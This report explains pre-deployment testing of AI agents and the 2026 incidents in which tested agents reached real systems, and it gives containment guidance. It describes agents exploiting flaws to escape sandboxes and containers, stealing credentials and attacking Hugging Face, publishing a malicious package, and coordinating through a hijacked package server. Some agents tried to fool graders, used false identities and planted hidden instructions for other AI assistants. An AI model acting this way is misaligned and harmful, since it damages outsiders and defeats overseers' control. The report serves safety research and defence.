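# Testing AI systems before release when the systems can act in the world

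## Testing before release, and what changes when the tested system can act

Pre-deployment testing means finding out what an AI model can do, and how it tends to behave, before its developer releases it. It mainly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, which come from a small number of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most are large language models, which learn from a vast body of text to predict the next word and are then trained further to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. Engineers do not program these abilities individually, so a developer learns what a new model can do largely by trying it. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published by an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, defines a safety evaluation as any test that aims to measure safety-relevant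 capabilities or behaviours of a model or system.

Testing a model that only writes text is like giving a written exam. The evaluator asks a question, the model answers, and a person or a program marks the answer. Evaluators now increasingly test agents, which are models connected to tools (a browser, code execution, a shell for running commands) that take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. To test an agent, the evaluator gives it a computer and lets it work.

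### Who runs the tests, and what depends on them

Developers do most of the testing themselves. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic test models throughout development, as Kumari describes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Developers also use third-party evaluators, which are outside organisations that build or run tests. The firm Irregular supplies environments for some of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. Two non-profits also do this work: SecureBio measures what models can do in biology, and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is best known for measuring how long a task a model can finish on its own. Some governments have their own testing bodies, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology is to test models from the major firms for cybersecurity and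 national security risks through its centre CAISI, according to a briefing from the Royal Australian Air Force.

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, partly because she thought a neutral organisation should develop tests for AI systems, and founded what became METR, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. The British AI Security Institute has been building its testing team since November 2023, and early on it arranged joint testing with its American counterpart. Open Philanthropy, which funds such work, notes that the two institutes used tasks built by outsiders, including hacking exercises from a collection called Cybench, when they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Anthropic began its own cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025 with the 40 Cybench exercises, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our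 cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

Through those years, test results were mostly used to argue that a model was safe to release because it could not do the dangerous thing. This is a very simple safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough in a given setting. The argument from inability works only while scores stay low. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, from January 2025, the researcher Buck Shlegeris predicted that such arguments would fail within a year. They no longer work for hacking, at least. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes agents that found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities during a test.

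Developers use test results to make several decisions. A safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for, the threshold at which it will treat a model as dangerous, and what it will do then. If a model scores high in hacking or biology, the developer may make the public version decline certain requests. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that if a model lies or does things nobody assigned to it, the developer may disclose the behaviour or postpone the release. Many developers publish results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model, but they often give little detail on how they obtained them. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic acknowledged in November 2026 that "safer than its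 predecessor" means that a model scored better on a set of tests that someone designed.

### What goes in and what comes out

A task is a single test with defined inputs and criteria for success. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, prompts and a loop in which to act. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together. A better harness can therefore change the same model's score. The evaluator sets a budget of steps, computing cost or time. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, from the first prompt to the end.

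Each run leaves a transcript, which records the model's actions, its tools' outputs and its reasoning. The reasoning, called the chain of thought, is the text the model writes before it acts or answers. A grader then scores the run. For a task with a checkable result, the grader is usually a small program, which is cheap to run and objective but may reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. A second model or a human expert has to judge open-ended work.

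Because a model's output varies from run to run, evaluators repeat each task. If an agent succeeds in each run with probability *p*, independently of the other runs, the chance of at least one success in *k* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance that all *k* succeed is *p*^*k*. With *p* = 0.75 and *k* = 3, these are about 98% and 42%. A company selling a customer-service agent cares about the 42%. For a dangerous capability, the 98% matters more because an attacker can usually try again.

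### Capability, propensity and the missing safeguards

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when it tries, while a propensity evaluation tests what it tends to do when it has a choice. Evaluators need both, because a dangerous ability does harm only if somebody or something uses it, and a bad tendency matters little in a system too weak to act on it.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical definition: a system has the capability to do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". Success in a test is good evidence of the capability, but after a failure the evaluator cannot be sure whether the model lacks the ability, or whether the prompt was poor, the tools unsuitable, the budget too small or the model unwilling. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, time and the removal of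 safeguards. It is never complete. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes the judgement that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and cites a model that gave bomb-making instructions to users who asked in Morse code, a weakness found only after release. Evaluators are also often short of time. SecureBio had four business days to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, NPR reports, while a voluntary standard for evaluators calls for 20 or more in many cases.

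Safeguards are the classifiers, system prompts and monitors that a released model ships with. A classifier is a program that screens requests, answers or actions, and a system prompt is a set of standing instructions from the developer or operator. Capability tests often run with these safeguards switched off. With the classifiers on, a hacking test would end at the first suspicious command, and the score would measure the classifier. The developer would not learn what an outsider could do after getting around that classifier. The test also could not show how strong a classifier the model needs, which is what the developer runs the test to find out. OpenAI and Anthropic both give this reason for the practice.

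Some tests remove more safeguards than others. In the tests that Anthropic reviewed in July 2026, the models ran without classifiers or the usual misuse monitoring, but they kept the safety training built into them. For some other tests, the company uses "helpful-only" versions, which also lack that training. In both cases, the test environment has to provide the protection that the missing safeguards would otherwise help provide. Anthropic acknowledges that this kind of testing is safe only with proper containment, and says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour it found in its own incidents.

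A propensity evaluation needs nearly the opposite setup, because it is meant to measure how a system behaves in actual use. In one example on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic gave Claude records of work sessions that contained hidden changes and asked it to summarise the work, without asking about the changes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned them 96.2% of the time. That figure applies to ordinary use only as far as the test resembles ordinary use, and nobody can list in advance the conditions that agents will face when they meet unknown systems and other companies' agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the less a deployer knows about those conditions, the more it must rely on testing capability.

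### A capture-the-flag run, step by step

Much of the testing that went wrong in 2026 used capture-the-flag tasks, security exercises in which the agent must break into a target and retrieve a hidden string called the flag.

1. The evaluators start two virtual machines on a closed network. One is for the agent. The other plays the web server of a made-up company, and on it they place a file with the flag, which only an administrator can open. The closed network is the sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep an agent from reaching anything outside it.
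2. The harness sends the model a prompt with the fictional scenario, the goal, the tools and the budget, say 200 commands. The prompt also states that there is no internet access. It prescribes no method.
3. The model writes a few lines of reasoning and then a command that asks which services the target offers. The harness executes the command and adds the output to the text that the model reads next.
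4. This loop repeats. The agent finds a login page, tries some common passwords and gets into an ordinary account, which cannot open the file. It looks around, follows two false leads, and comes upon an old backup with an administrator's password in it.
5. With that password it opens the file and submits the string.
6. The grader compares the string with the correct one. A match scores 1. If the agent uses up its 200 commands first, the run scores 0.
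7. The harness stores the transcript, and the evaluators delete both machines and start again. After ten runs with seven successes they report a rate of 70%.

The test can be scored without anyone watching these steps, and the grader in step 6 receives only the string, with no information about how the system produced it. Real tests follow the same plan at a much larger scale. OpenAI gave each run its own isolated container with a shell, Python, a browser and a way to install software packages, though the exact configuration varied.

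The tasks, and perhaps the runs, have also grown longer. METR measures this as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, generally 50% or 80%, where length is the time human testers need. METR updated the series in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays figures from the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months.

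These figures are hours of human labour, so an agent may finish the same work much faster. They also come from tasks with checkable results. In the same update, models did much worse on work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* goes further, arguing from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that horizons in real work are much shorter and grow more slowly. He may well be right about office and research work, but capture-the-flag tasks are among the easiest to check, so the longer figures are probably the better guide for them.

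### Three assumptions that fail for an agent

For practical purposes, evaluators of text-only models could assume that a test had no outside effects, that the model could not alter the measurement, and that its behaviour did not depend on how it interpreted the situation.

When a text-only model answers a question about hacking, the answer is text in a log and has no further effect unless a person acts on it. An agent's output is already an action, so if the sandbox in the example had an open internet connection, the command in step 3 could reach a real company's server. A test-time effect is any change that a test causes in the world outside it. A containment failure is a case in which a tested agent reaches systems or people outside the intended environment, whatever the cause. An out-of-scope action is an action against a system or person that the test was not meant to include, whether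 or not there was a sandbox. An out-of-scope action can happen without a containment failure. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a test, and that the model took unauthorised actions there; no sandbox had failed. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic later found models had also misused live websites in tests other than hacking exercises. Testers can no longer assume that a model's output has no effect until a person acts on it, which affects the test environment, the monitoring and who is responsible for any damage.

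A text-only model could earn a good score for a bad reason, for example because the question had appeared in its training data, but it could not look up the answers or tamper with the scoring during the test. An agent with a shell may be working on machines that also hold answers, logs or parts of the scoring program. Reward hacking means getting the score by a route the test's designers did not intend, and a grader that only compares strings will pass it. The unintended route is sometimes better, though. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. Agents can also make the statistics unreliable without touching the grader. The formulas for repeated runs assume that the runs are independent, but at OpenAI agents left one another notes on a shared package server, so one run could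 begin with what another had discovered.

A model will usually answer a chemistry question the same way whether or not it thinks the question is part of a test, but it may act differently if it thinks it is being tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that it has already influenced the results of tests of behaviour. OpenAI found that, over some stages of training, models came to reason more about how a scenario is graded or overseen. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that there is strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks to pursue a long-term goal.

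An agent can also mistake the real world for a test. In Anthropic's incidents, the prompt had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and they took real companies' systems for part of the exercise. This mistake makes testing more dangerous. A model that correctly believes it is being tested may also behave better than it will in use. Both beliefs make behavior in a test a less reliable guide to behavior after release.

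## The 2026 cases in which tests reached real systems

In 2026, agents under test broke into real companies' systems, published malicious code and tried to deceive real people. The cases involve four large developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta), the UK's AI Security Institute and the research company Trajectory Labs. Anthropic's agents had an internet connection that the testers did not know about. OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed environment, while the AI Security Institute had deliberately connected its agents to the internet.

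### Anthropic: a connection left open by mistake

Anthropic has found four incidents, in seven runs, in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises in an environment that Irregular built. The models had internet access, contrary to their prompts, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular. The prompts also did not limit where the models could look for the flag. In each run, one agent worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

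The earliest incident dates from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The agent accidentally cut off its own target with a wrong network setting, which made the exercise impossible to solve. It tried to end the run, but a fault in the harness blocked the command, and it tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts, it kept searching and reached a third party's machine. It found a password in a file there and used it to gain administrator control. It then collected more credentials, changed settings to make the machine easier to get into, and read the personal information of one person connected with the third party. The run ended when the agent used up its budget.

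The other three incidents happened from April onwards. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user in a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the agent attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without success, then came across a real company with a nearly identical name and attacked its live internet application instead. It downloaded the users' email addresses, copied chat histories and deleted a user account. Three other runs of the same exercise attacked the same company. Across the four runs, the agent took passwords and other credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In its first report, in July, Anthropic called this the most serious damage it had found, but mentioned only the access to data, not the deleted user account. The agent also found accounts in the company's system that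 Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left there.

Claude Mythos 5 did less damage, but Anthropic is more worried about how it behaved. Its exercise included a fictional company's instructions for new programmers to install a Python package that didn't exist on PyPI, the public registry for most Python software. The agent wrote a malicious package and published it on the real PyPI under the missing package's name, so that the fictional company's machines would install it. It spent most of the run getting a PyPI account. It tried many email providers, looked for a phone number to register with, and at one point tried to find money to pay for a number.

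PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies, which routinely install new packages in sandboxes to check them for malware, so the figure probably overstates how widely the damage spread. One company's scanner did leak its credentials to the agent, which used them to enter the company's live database. Few people outside security companies had a reason to install a package whose name came from a fictional document, but anyone who did so within that hour would have run the same code.

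The remaining incident involved an internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5. Its target machine, set to run for 24 hours, shut down in the middle of the exercise. The model scanned roughly 9,000 addresses looking for a replacement. It broke into one company's application with basic, well-known techniques, downloaded files and installed a script for controlling the machine remotely. Later it recognised the name of a real company and stopped. But when Anthropic repeatedly re-ran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

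Milder cases may have gone unnoticed. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs and missed the January incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, filtered them for signs of internet access, and had Claude read the 9.2 million that remained. It found no other case of similar or worse severity. But Anthropic was examining itself, and its own model did most of the reading. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently.

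### OpenAI: a flaw in the software around the agents

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems behind Hugging Face's live website, where developers share AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the agents were working on ExploitGym, a capability evaluation in which models try to write exploits, which are pieces of code that use known flaws in a program to break into it.

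Two models took part. An internal research model did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and did not intend to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, had a smaller role. OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers and reduced its other safeguards for the test.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. But they all fetched software packages from the same internal server. They turned it into a message board and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in the server's software.

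This had begun by 12 May, when an agent in a training run could not get a file it needed and left a note on the server asking other agents for it. Later that month, more than six weeks before the July attack, agents in another OpenAI research project reached the internet and used Hugging Face users' exposed credentials to create a repository (a store for code or data) on the site without permission. OpenAI has no evidence that this episode is connected with the July attack. In late June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the package server, and their heavy use brought it down on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the route they had used and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

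*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the best count of what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. On the evening of 8 July, an agent whose task had no solution started a new message board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents assigned work to others. Groups of dozens or hundreds looked for a way to fool the program that scored the test, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of one of these projects. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack's main purpose was to learn how the scoring program worked. About 700 agents joined the attack, although the reasoning in their transcripts shows that they recognised it was out of scope.

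The agents got into Hugging Face with credentials that its users had left exposed online, combined with flaws in the site's own software. In under 13 hours they went from running code on a single machine to administrator-level access in several clusters, which are groups of machines that run a service together. According to OpenAI, they:

- ran code on 41 production workers, the machines that process datasets for the live site;
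- copied four private code repositories;
- collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, databases, internal network and staff messaging;
- downloaded private data from users' accounts, including a 731-megabyte file from CyberGym, a security benchmark, and moved some private data into public repositories.

One agent also changed a private code repository and proposed adding the change to the main code. The proposal was a draft, and nothing from it reached the live service.

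The agents also used other outsiders' accounts and machines for the attack. A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had put a CyberGym application online without requiring a login. An agent took control of that customer's part of the system and used it as a base. Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, told Axios that the incident did not compromise Modal's own platform. On another platform, which OpenAI refers to only as Organization 1, agents used one person's exposed credentials to store stolen credentials and attack tools. OpenAI found no evidence of harm there beyond the use of that account.

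The tests also affected OpenAI's own systems. On 9 July an agent began replacing a trusted piece of test software with a version it controlled, although OpenAI found no sign that any machine ran the replacement. On 19 July agents gained administrator control of part of the company's research infrastructure. They read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also created public access points that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. Another internal model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, carried out some of this activity. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or its products. Late in the afternoon of 19 July, an agent solved its assigned challenge in the intended way, three minutes before staff began to stop the runs.

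The evidence is better for the number of agents than for the damage. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and worked from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Their figures of 1,200 and 700 are rough because a small part of the activity was missing from their data and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not check the company's account of the incident or examine the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure. The list of what the agents took comes from OpenAI, which had the security firm CrowdStrike check its main findings.

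### The AI Security Institute: internet access by design

The *Incident Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers a single exercise from July 2026, which compared an existing cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, with a new one. AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and to test them under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. The models' cyber classifiers were also off. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

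Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs went out of scope (21%), compared with one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%) and none of the 44 runs with the other five models. The runs were not independent, which weakens the comparison between the models. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. An agent also left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers store and develop code together, offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them.

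In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, who review changes that outsiders propose, and created several false identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly questioned the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people messages and files, some containing harmful code, and planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants.

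The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, though it says some actions had limited effects in contained circumstances. For example, a member of the public opened the malicious code, but suspected what it was and did so in an isolated environment. The maintainer and the other people the agents contacted were also drawn into a deception without being asked, which is a burden even if no computer was damaged. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the attempt failed only because people were vigilant.

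Most of AISI's task prompts allowed a solution within the exercise, but some were misconfigured, which gave the agent reason to think there was none. This does not fully explain why agents went out of scope, because they also did so in runs where they had the instructions they needed. The prompts did not forbid using the internet against outsiders or deceiving people. AISI had thought such instructions unnecessary for models trained to act as their developers intend (alignment training). It now says it was too slow to revisit the risk of open internet access as models improved.

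XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both followed up on the case and found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested, but that they disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they recognise the test.

AISI's ten runs out of 122 come to about one in 12, and the six out of 141,006 that Anthropic reported in July come to about one in 23,500. This roughly two-thousandfold difference doesn't show how much more likely AISI's agents were to misbehave, because the counting methods and test conditions differed. Anthropic counted only runs in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, and its total included every run where internet access was possible, whether or not the model found it. AISI counted attempts as well as successes,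 and all its agents had internet access from the start. Neither figure gives a general rate for agents under test.

### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI

In October 2026 agents attacked a website again, this time in a propensity evaluation. Trajectory Labs wanted to see whether agents would do unauthorised things when a task was impossible, as TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* explains. It asked them to retrieve the official answers to FrontierMath problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them not to give up. FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems that developers use to measure their models. It is maintained by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

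On 20 October about 40 agents began probing Epoch's real website for administrators' credentials and the private records of FrontierMath tests. Epoch noticed and set up a channel through which the agents could write to its staff. In three hours the agents sent 487 messages, some of which impersonated Epoch employees, and 36,411 requests to an access point that Epoch had planted for them. They tried more than 200 times to reach the private test records. Trajectory Labs discovered this when it read the transcripts, and told Epoch the next morning.

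The two organisations then moved the test to a copy of the website. On 23 October some agents recognised the copy and returned to the real site, despite controls that Trajectory Labs had added to stop them. From 26 October Epoch agreed to take part in further experiments with internet access, which produced more than 65,000 further requests. These requests differ from the ones on 20 October because Epoch knew about the test and had consented to it.

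Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* lists three events in October and reports that the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory Labs suspended all its tests on 2 November, according to Geekweek Interia's *Niewinny asystent?*, and has acknowledged failings in its procedures, including running experiments without consent.

This case is unusual because the safeguards were reportedly on. In the incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI, the testers had switched off protections that a public model would have. Trajectory Labs says its agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon with the protections that Google builds into the service for outside developers, though Epoch has not independently verified which model it was. If Trajectory Labs is right, those protections did not prevent the attempts. Trajectory Labs designed the task to put agents under pressure, so the number of attempts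 is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

### Google, Meta and other cases at OpenAI

Irregular also ran a hacking test of Google's Gemini in May 2026, in which the model got into the websites of three real companies. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported the case in September. According to Google's account, which Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026) relays from The Verge, the model found public information online and guessed the credentials for websites that it took to be part of the exercise. Google called it a case of mistaken identity. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that the model stopped in all three instances and had "acted appropriately".

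That may be a fair description of the moment when the model stopped, but it is less convincing for what came before, because Google says the model had already guessed a password and entered a real company's site. The case closely resembles Anthropic's incident with Opus 4.7, in which a model also mistook a real company for a fictional one. The Google case appears to have done less damage, but only Google has described what the model did inside the websites.

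Bot Mutiny reports that The Verge also linked Irregular to similar incidents involving Meta and OpenAI. OpenAI has had at least two cases besides the Hugging Face attack. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on the day AISI published its findings, OpenAI disclosed that two more of its models had escaped their tests and that one had broken into a real website. The OpenAI incident linked to Irregular may be one of these.

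Irregular was involved in cases at four developers, which suggests that they share a risk. An outside supplier can build better and more varied exercises than a developer could build alone, which is one reason Anthropic uses one. But if several developers use the same supplier, a mistake in its environments, or a misunderstanding about who should close the connection, can affect all of them. None of the four would necessarily see that the others had the same problem.

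### Sorting the cases by cause

The table below sorts the cases by how the agents came to reach real systems. To catch a path left open by mistake, someone needs to check the connections before a test begins. Such a check would not have revealed the flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited, because nobody knew about them. At AISI it would have found no mistaken connection, because AISI had chosen to give the agents the access they had. The failure there lay in what the agents did with that access.

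The Trajectory Labs case is harder to classify. The agents could reach Epoch's live site on 20 October, and three days later they got around controls meant to keep them away from it. The table places the case under internet access by design because it seems to have started that way.

Sorting the cases this way does not explain why a model attacked a real system once it could reach one. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. After studying the transcripts further, it concluded that its models had also acted recklessly and explained away evidence that the targets were real. An open connection and a reckless model can both cause the same incident. In several cases, the agent turned to outside systems only after its assigned task had become impossible or it had failed at the task for a long time.

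| Cause | Test and model | Outsiders reached | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open path by mistake | Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | One third party | Theft of credentials, changes to settings, access to one person's information |
| Open path by mistake | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | A company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | Theft of credentials and user data, deletion of a user account |
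| Open path by mistake | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that ran a malicious package | Theft of one security company's credentials, entry to its database |
| Open path by mistake | Anthropic, internal research model | About 9,000 addresses scanned, one company's application entered | Downloads of files, installation of a remote-control script |
| Unknown software flaw | OpenAI, internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Hugging Face, a Modal customer, a user of Organization 1 | Code run on 41 production workers, theft of credentials, private code and data |
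| Internet access by design | AISI, mainly Claude Mythos 5 | Open-source maintainers and other people online | Attempted deception and sabotage, limited effects, no resulting real-world harm found |
| Internet access by design, later also a way around controls | Trajectory Labs, reportedly Gemini 4 Argon | Epoch AI | Attempted break-ins and impersonation of staff, no access to private data |
| Unclear | Google, Gemini | Three companies' websites | Unauthorised entry, extent unclear |
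| Unclear | OpenAI, two further models | At least one website | Unauthorised entry, extent unclear |
| Unclear | Meta | Unclear | Unclear |

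## Building an environment that contains the agent

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, until July 2026. When that configuration was wrong, nothing else kept its agents off the internet. A well-built test environment has several layers: the machine the agent works on, the boundary of its network, the services it may use, the credentials it holds, and the instructions that tell it what is in scope. Each layer stops something different, and each failed somewhere in 2026.

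### The isolated machine

Evaluators give the agent a machine of its own so that its commands cannot affect the computer underneath, the evaluator's other systems or other runs. They commonly use a container or a virtual machine. Containers keep programs apart but share one kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine simulates a whole computer, with its own kernel. Containers start faster and cost less, which matters in a test with thousands of runs, but a flaw in the shared kernel can let a program escape the container.

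On 19 July, agents at OpenAI broke out of their containers. According to OpenAI, the kernel under the containers had a recently published flaw, and the agents adapted the published attack code to take control of the underlying machine. From there they moved to connected systems. Virtual machines are harder to escape, but they don't guarantee containment either. On 9 July, two agents had separately gained administrator control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. One then tried to reach the internet directly, but network controls blocked it.

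In the British test, no agent escaped the virtual machines, and AISI found none that tried. This isolation protected the institute's own systems but not the programmers whom the agents contacted online. A virtual machine protects the computer it runs on, so the next layer of containment has to control what the agent does on the internet.

### The network boundary

The network boundary is a set of firewall rules that limit which addresses the agent's machine may contact. The safest approach is to block every address except those on an approved list. The rules have to be kept outside the agent's machine, because an agent with administrator control of that machine could otherwise rewrite them.

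The simplest failure is that nobody turns the rules on. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg in November that his company had not configured the isolation controls for the tests that went wrong (EconoTimes, *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, 2026). An agent may also gain control of the system that sets the rules, as OpenAI's agents did when they created public access points on 19 July. OpenAI's new design therefore includes controls to stop a compromised machine from changing its own boundary.

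A boundary can also enforce every rule correctly and still leak, if one of the exceptions leads outside.

### Permitted services and transitive access

An agent that writes software needs packages, the ready-made components that programmers build with. OpenAI did not want its agents to fetch packages from the public internet, so it ran an internal server that kept copies and fetched new ones on request. It was reasonable to let the agents contact the server and to let the server contact the internet, but together these permissions gave the agents a path to the internet. Reaching a forbidden system through a permitted one is called transitive access.

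Testers can check for indirect routes out of the environment by drawing every system as a point, with an arrow from each system to every other system it can send requests to. A firewall rule may remove the arrow from the agent to the internet but leave a path through the package server. The environment is sealed only if the agent has no path to the outside, direct or indirect. A package server normally forwards only requests for packages, but a flaw in its software can make it forward any request.

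The rebuilt package server no longer had the flaws that OpenAI knew about, but less than 48 hours after it went online, agents reached an outside website through a different flaw that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker had known about. As long as the server kept its own connection to the internet, a flaw in its code could let agents out of the environment.

OpenAI also ran a web service through which some research agents could view internet pages under central controls. In May, agents used the service to send data as well as read pages, and they set up a small program on Hugging Face that fetched other pages for them. An agent allowed to use a website that runs its users' programs may therefore be able to reach many other sites through it.

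Containment also depends on the paths between runs. Agents could leave messages on the package server because they were allowed to write to it, and at first they could do this without exploiting a software flaw.

### Credentials

Credentials such as passwords, keys and access tokens limit what a service will let a person or program do. Good practice is to give each run its own short-lived credential with only the rights the task needs. OpenAI gave many runs the same credential for its package server, so an agent could read what any other agent had left there. In late June, agents found a flaw that let them exchange the shared credential for an administrator's.

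Credentials can also outlast the run. On 19 July, agents in a separate test found key material that earlier agents had left in a publicly readable part of the server, and used it to make themselves administrators again. Deleting a machine after each run does not remove secrets that the agent has copied elsewhere.

Anthropic now asks its partners to keep the model's API keys outside the test environment. The harness needs a key to send requests to the model, but the agent doesn't, and an agent that finds one could use it to make unplanned requests.

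None of this covers other people's credentials. On 10 July, one of OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. An evaluator cannot revoke credentials that belong to someone else, and can only prevent an agent from using them by blocking its access to the service that accepts them.

### Instructions about scope

The evaluator can use the prompt to tell the agent which targets belong to the exercise and what it may do to them. These instructions don't block any actions, but they matter when another layer of containment has failed or when the evaluator has deliberately left internet access open.

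In the incidents, Anthropic's prompts contained claims such as "You do not have internet access". Its new guidance is to use instructions instead, such as "You should not access the internet". An instruction like this still applies if someone misconfigures the network and leaves the connection open, which would make the claim false.

Some evidence suggests that such instructions help. Anthropic re-ran Claude Opus 4.7 from points in its incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and the model went ahead much less often. OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face attack, can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the harness and system prompt of its commercial products. That result is preliminary, and because OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, it does not show how much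 the prompt's wording contributed.

An agent can pursue the wrong target even when its prompt identifies the right one. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that the prompt gave the fictional company's internal addresses, but a handful of agents targeted a real website with the same name.

Agents are more likely to test all these layers when the task cannot be solved. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved in OpenAI's own tests. These 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Some of the 198 may be solvable but very hard. Even so, checking that a task can be solved inside the environment helps contain the agent as well as making the test better.

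### What the arithmetic requires

The formula for at least one success in repeated runs also applies to containment failures. Anthropic's first review included 141,006 runs. If each run had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of a containment failure, the chance of at least one failure would be about 76%. Reducing that to 1% over the same number of runs would require a failure chance of about 1 in 14 million per run.

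A single layer that reliable is hard to imagine, which is why it helps to have several. If two layers each fail independently in 1 run in 1,000, both fail in 1 run in a million. Over 141,006 runs, that leaves about a 13% chance that an agent gets through at least once.

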